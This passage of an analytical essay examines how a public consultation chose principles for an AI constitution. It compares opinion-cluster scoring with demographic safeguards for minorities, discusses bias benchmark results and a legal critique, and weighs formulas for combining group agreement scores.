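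A demographic test would catch the problem only if the organisers had asked about sight and were willing to report results for 40 people. Konya and colleagues didn't include blindness or any other disability in their breakdown, and their minimum of 100 people per group would have excluded a group of 40 anyway. Clustering doesn't require anyone to anticipate which attributes will matter, but it detects only disagreements that involve many people or many statements.

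### What the lower bias scores show

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's existing one, with the same data, settings and number of training steps. They then tested both on BBQ, which includes questions that lack the information needed to answer them. A biased model tends to answer these with a stereotype. The model trained on the public constitution had lower bias scores on all nine social dimensions in the test, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability. The two models did about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics.

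A developer can therefore select principles without using demographic groups and still get a model that stereotypes those groups less. This is useful because critics might expect a method that ignores social attributes to neglect the people who have them. It does not show that grouping people by opinion caused the improvement, because the two constitutions came from different authors and shared only about half their ideas. To isolate the effect of the clusters, researchers would need to train more models on statements from the same set of 275, choosing those with the most votes overall or those whose lowest support in any demographic group was highest.

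Those selections might have turned out much the same, since participants mostly agreed. On the median statement, the shares of agree and disagree votes differed by 75 percentage points. The content of the principles is a simpler explanation for the lower scores. One principle favours answers that are accessible to people with disabilities, and Huang and colleagues suggest it may explain the large improvement on that dimension. The researchers also supplied 21 statements to start the discussion, including several against racism, sexism and discrimination. They trained only one model on each constitution, so chance variation between training runs may also have contributed.

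The test measures stereotyping, not whether a group accepts the rules. A model could score perfectly on questions about blind people and still answer blind users with diagrams. Huang and colleagues did not break down the votes by demographic group, partly to protect privacy and partly to avoid claiming that their data represented any group. The published results therefore don't show whether most members of some social group rejected one of the 75 principles.

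### Whether the smaller cluster lost

In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, the legal scholar Caputo (2026) compares aligning a model with guiding a judge and argues that the public constitution does too little for minorities. He describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority" and says that the constitution left out the values of Group B, the smaller cluster. As evidence, he cites statements on which the clusters strongly disagreed, including that AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities and that it should put the common good above individual preferences or rights.

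This misdescribes the scoring rule. Suppose all 708 people in the larger cluster agreed with a statement, along with 40% of the 386 in the smaller one. Overall support would be about 79%, enough to win almost any referendum, but the statement would fail because the product of the two clusters' support rates would be only 0.40. In the invented population, the majority view Y has 63% support overall, but 15% in one cluster and 95% in the other. Its product is about 0.14, so it would fail along with X.

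The rejected statements are consistent with this. Huang and colleagues list two opposing proposals that failed because the clusters disagreed. One was the statement about the common good, and the other put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. Majority rule would probably have favoured one side, but the constitution contains neither proposal. Caputo is right that the constitution lacks values peculiar to Group B, but it also lacks values peculiar to Group A.

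His criticism is stronger if protection means getting one's view included. The product rule lets a large cluster block a principle but not add one that the other cluster rejects, whereas justified representation reserves places for minority views with enough support. The product rule also relies on majorities within each cluster, so up to 27% of the smaller cluster, about 100 people, could have objected to a principle that passed.

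The model must still respond to users who ask whether the common good should outweigh individual rights, even if a principle on that question is blocked from the constitution. Caputo calls such models majoritarian because they tend to repeat whatever is most common in their training data. Where he is right, removing a divisive principle may leave the majority's view in place by default. On political questions, though, the public constitution seems to have made the model more reserved. The model matched the surveyed opinions of every ideological group, from very conservative to very liberal, 2 to 3 percentage points less well than the other model. Huang and colleagues attribute this to more frequent refusals to give an opinion.

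Caputo recommends adding higher-ranking principles that protect minority rights and tell a model when those rights should override majority opinion. A consultation of this kind seems unlikely to produce them. The statement about marginalised communities came closest to what he wants, but disagreement between the clusters counted against it. Protecting an opinion cluster from a principle it disliked meant leaving out a protection for demographic minorities. Principles on equal treatment and on accessibility for people with disabilities were included because most people in both clusters already agreed with them.

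### When the two protections coincide

The two groupings give the same result if they put the same people together. If everyone in group A belonged to one voting cluster and everyone in B to the other, X would score 0.30 or 0.195 whichever grouping a researcher used. But Sorensen and colleagues found that in some datasets real clusters closely match the groups pollsters record, while in others they hardly match at all.

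Overwhelming support also protects both kinds of minority, provided they are large enough. If a share p of the population agrees with a statement, then in any group that makes up a share w of the population, agreement is at least

1 − (1 − p)/w,

or zero if this is negative. It doesn't matter whether the group consists of people of the same age or people with similar opinions. With 95% support overall, agreement in a group of 200 out of 1,000 must be at least 75%, because there are only 50 objectors to go round. The 40 blind people have no such guarantee and could all be opposed. At 81%, the highest overall support that Konya and colleagues recorded, agreement in a group of 200 could be as low as 5%.

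Protecting one kind of minority does not always protect the other. When objectors share an outlook but no social attribute, like the opponents of X, who are spread across A and B, a demographic test averages their objection away. A cluster test does the same to people who share an attribute and one strong objection but otherwise vote like everyone else. Neither test helps people who are too few and too scattered to stand out in any group, such as the 50 holders of Z.

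### The cost of using both

The most cautious approach is to score each statement by its lowest agreement in any demographic group or voting cluster. In the invented population, X would then score 0.05, its agreement in the larger cluster, and the diagram rule would score 0.10, its agreement among blind participants. Both would fail, each because one kind of minority rejected it, even though it scored higher on the test for the other kind.

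But each extra group gives a statement another chance to fail, even if the groups don't really disagree. Konya and colleagues reported results for 19 groups. If support were exactly 80% in all 19, and a researcher took a separate random sample of 100 people from each, the lowest result would average about 73% by chance alone. The groups in their study overlap and many are much larger than 100, so the effect on their own figures would be smaller. Multiplying the figures would lower the score far more, since the product of 19 values of 0.8 is about 0.014. The product is workable for two clusters, but a test that combines many groups would need the minimum or something less strict.

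A random panel also has to be large to include enough members of a small group. It would need about 2,500 people to include 100 who are blind. Recruiting the group directly would be cheaper, but few consultations do this. Moats and Ganguly reviewed the ten projects that OpenAI had funded, including the one on Remesh, in *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?* (2024). They found that only one specifically targeted groups that a representative sample might neglect, namely people with disabilities in the United States and people from the Global South. Most of the other project teams assumed that participants should be representative and that the aim was consensus.

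To use both groupings, organisers must collect social attributes as well as votes, which gives up the privacy that Huang and colleagues wanted to preserve. They can then check the panel against a census, but they have to decide which attributes count and accept that some vetoes will harm other minorities. A combined minimum can only exclude more statements, so it could not have brought back the excluded statement about marginalised communities.

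Konya and colleagues propose a more flexible score that could soften these vetoes. It is a weighted average of agreement across groups, which may be demographic groups, clusters or both. Each group's weight is

e^(α(b − a)) × s^β,

where a is agreement in that group, b is the lowest agreement in any group, and s is the group's share of the population. A higher α gives more weight to the groups that agree least, and a lower β gives more weight to small groups. For the diagram rule, with blind people as one group and everyone else as the other, setting α to 0 and β to 1 gives the overall average, 92%. Lowering β to one half gives 81%, and lowering it to 0 gives 52.5%. As α grows very large, the score falls to 10%. The votes are the same each time, so whoever sets α and β largely decides how much a small group's objection matters. Konya and colleagues leave the choice open and say that it may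 depend on the situation.

A low score could also lead to a revision instead of a veto. Revel and Pénigaud argue that results from such platforms should inform collective decisions without binding them. Organisers could select statements using clusters, check support among demographic groups, and ask objectors what is wrong with any statement that scores poorly. Blind participants might accept the diagram rule if every diagram came with a full text description, and few other people would have a reason to object to that change. The process on Remesh already included a second panel that commented on the draft, so the main extra work would be identifying the objectors and going back to them.
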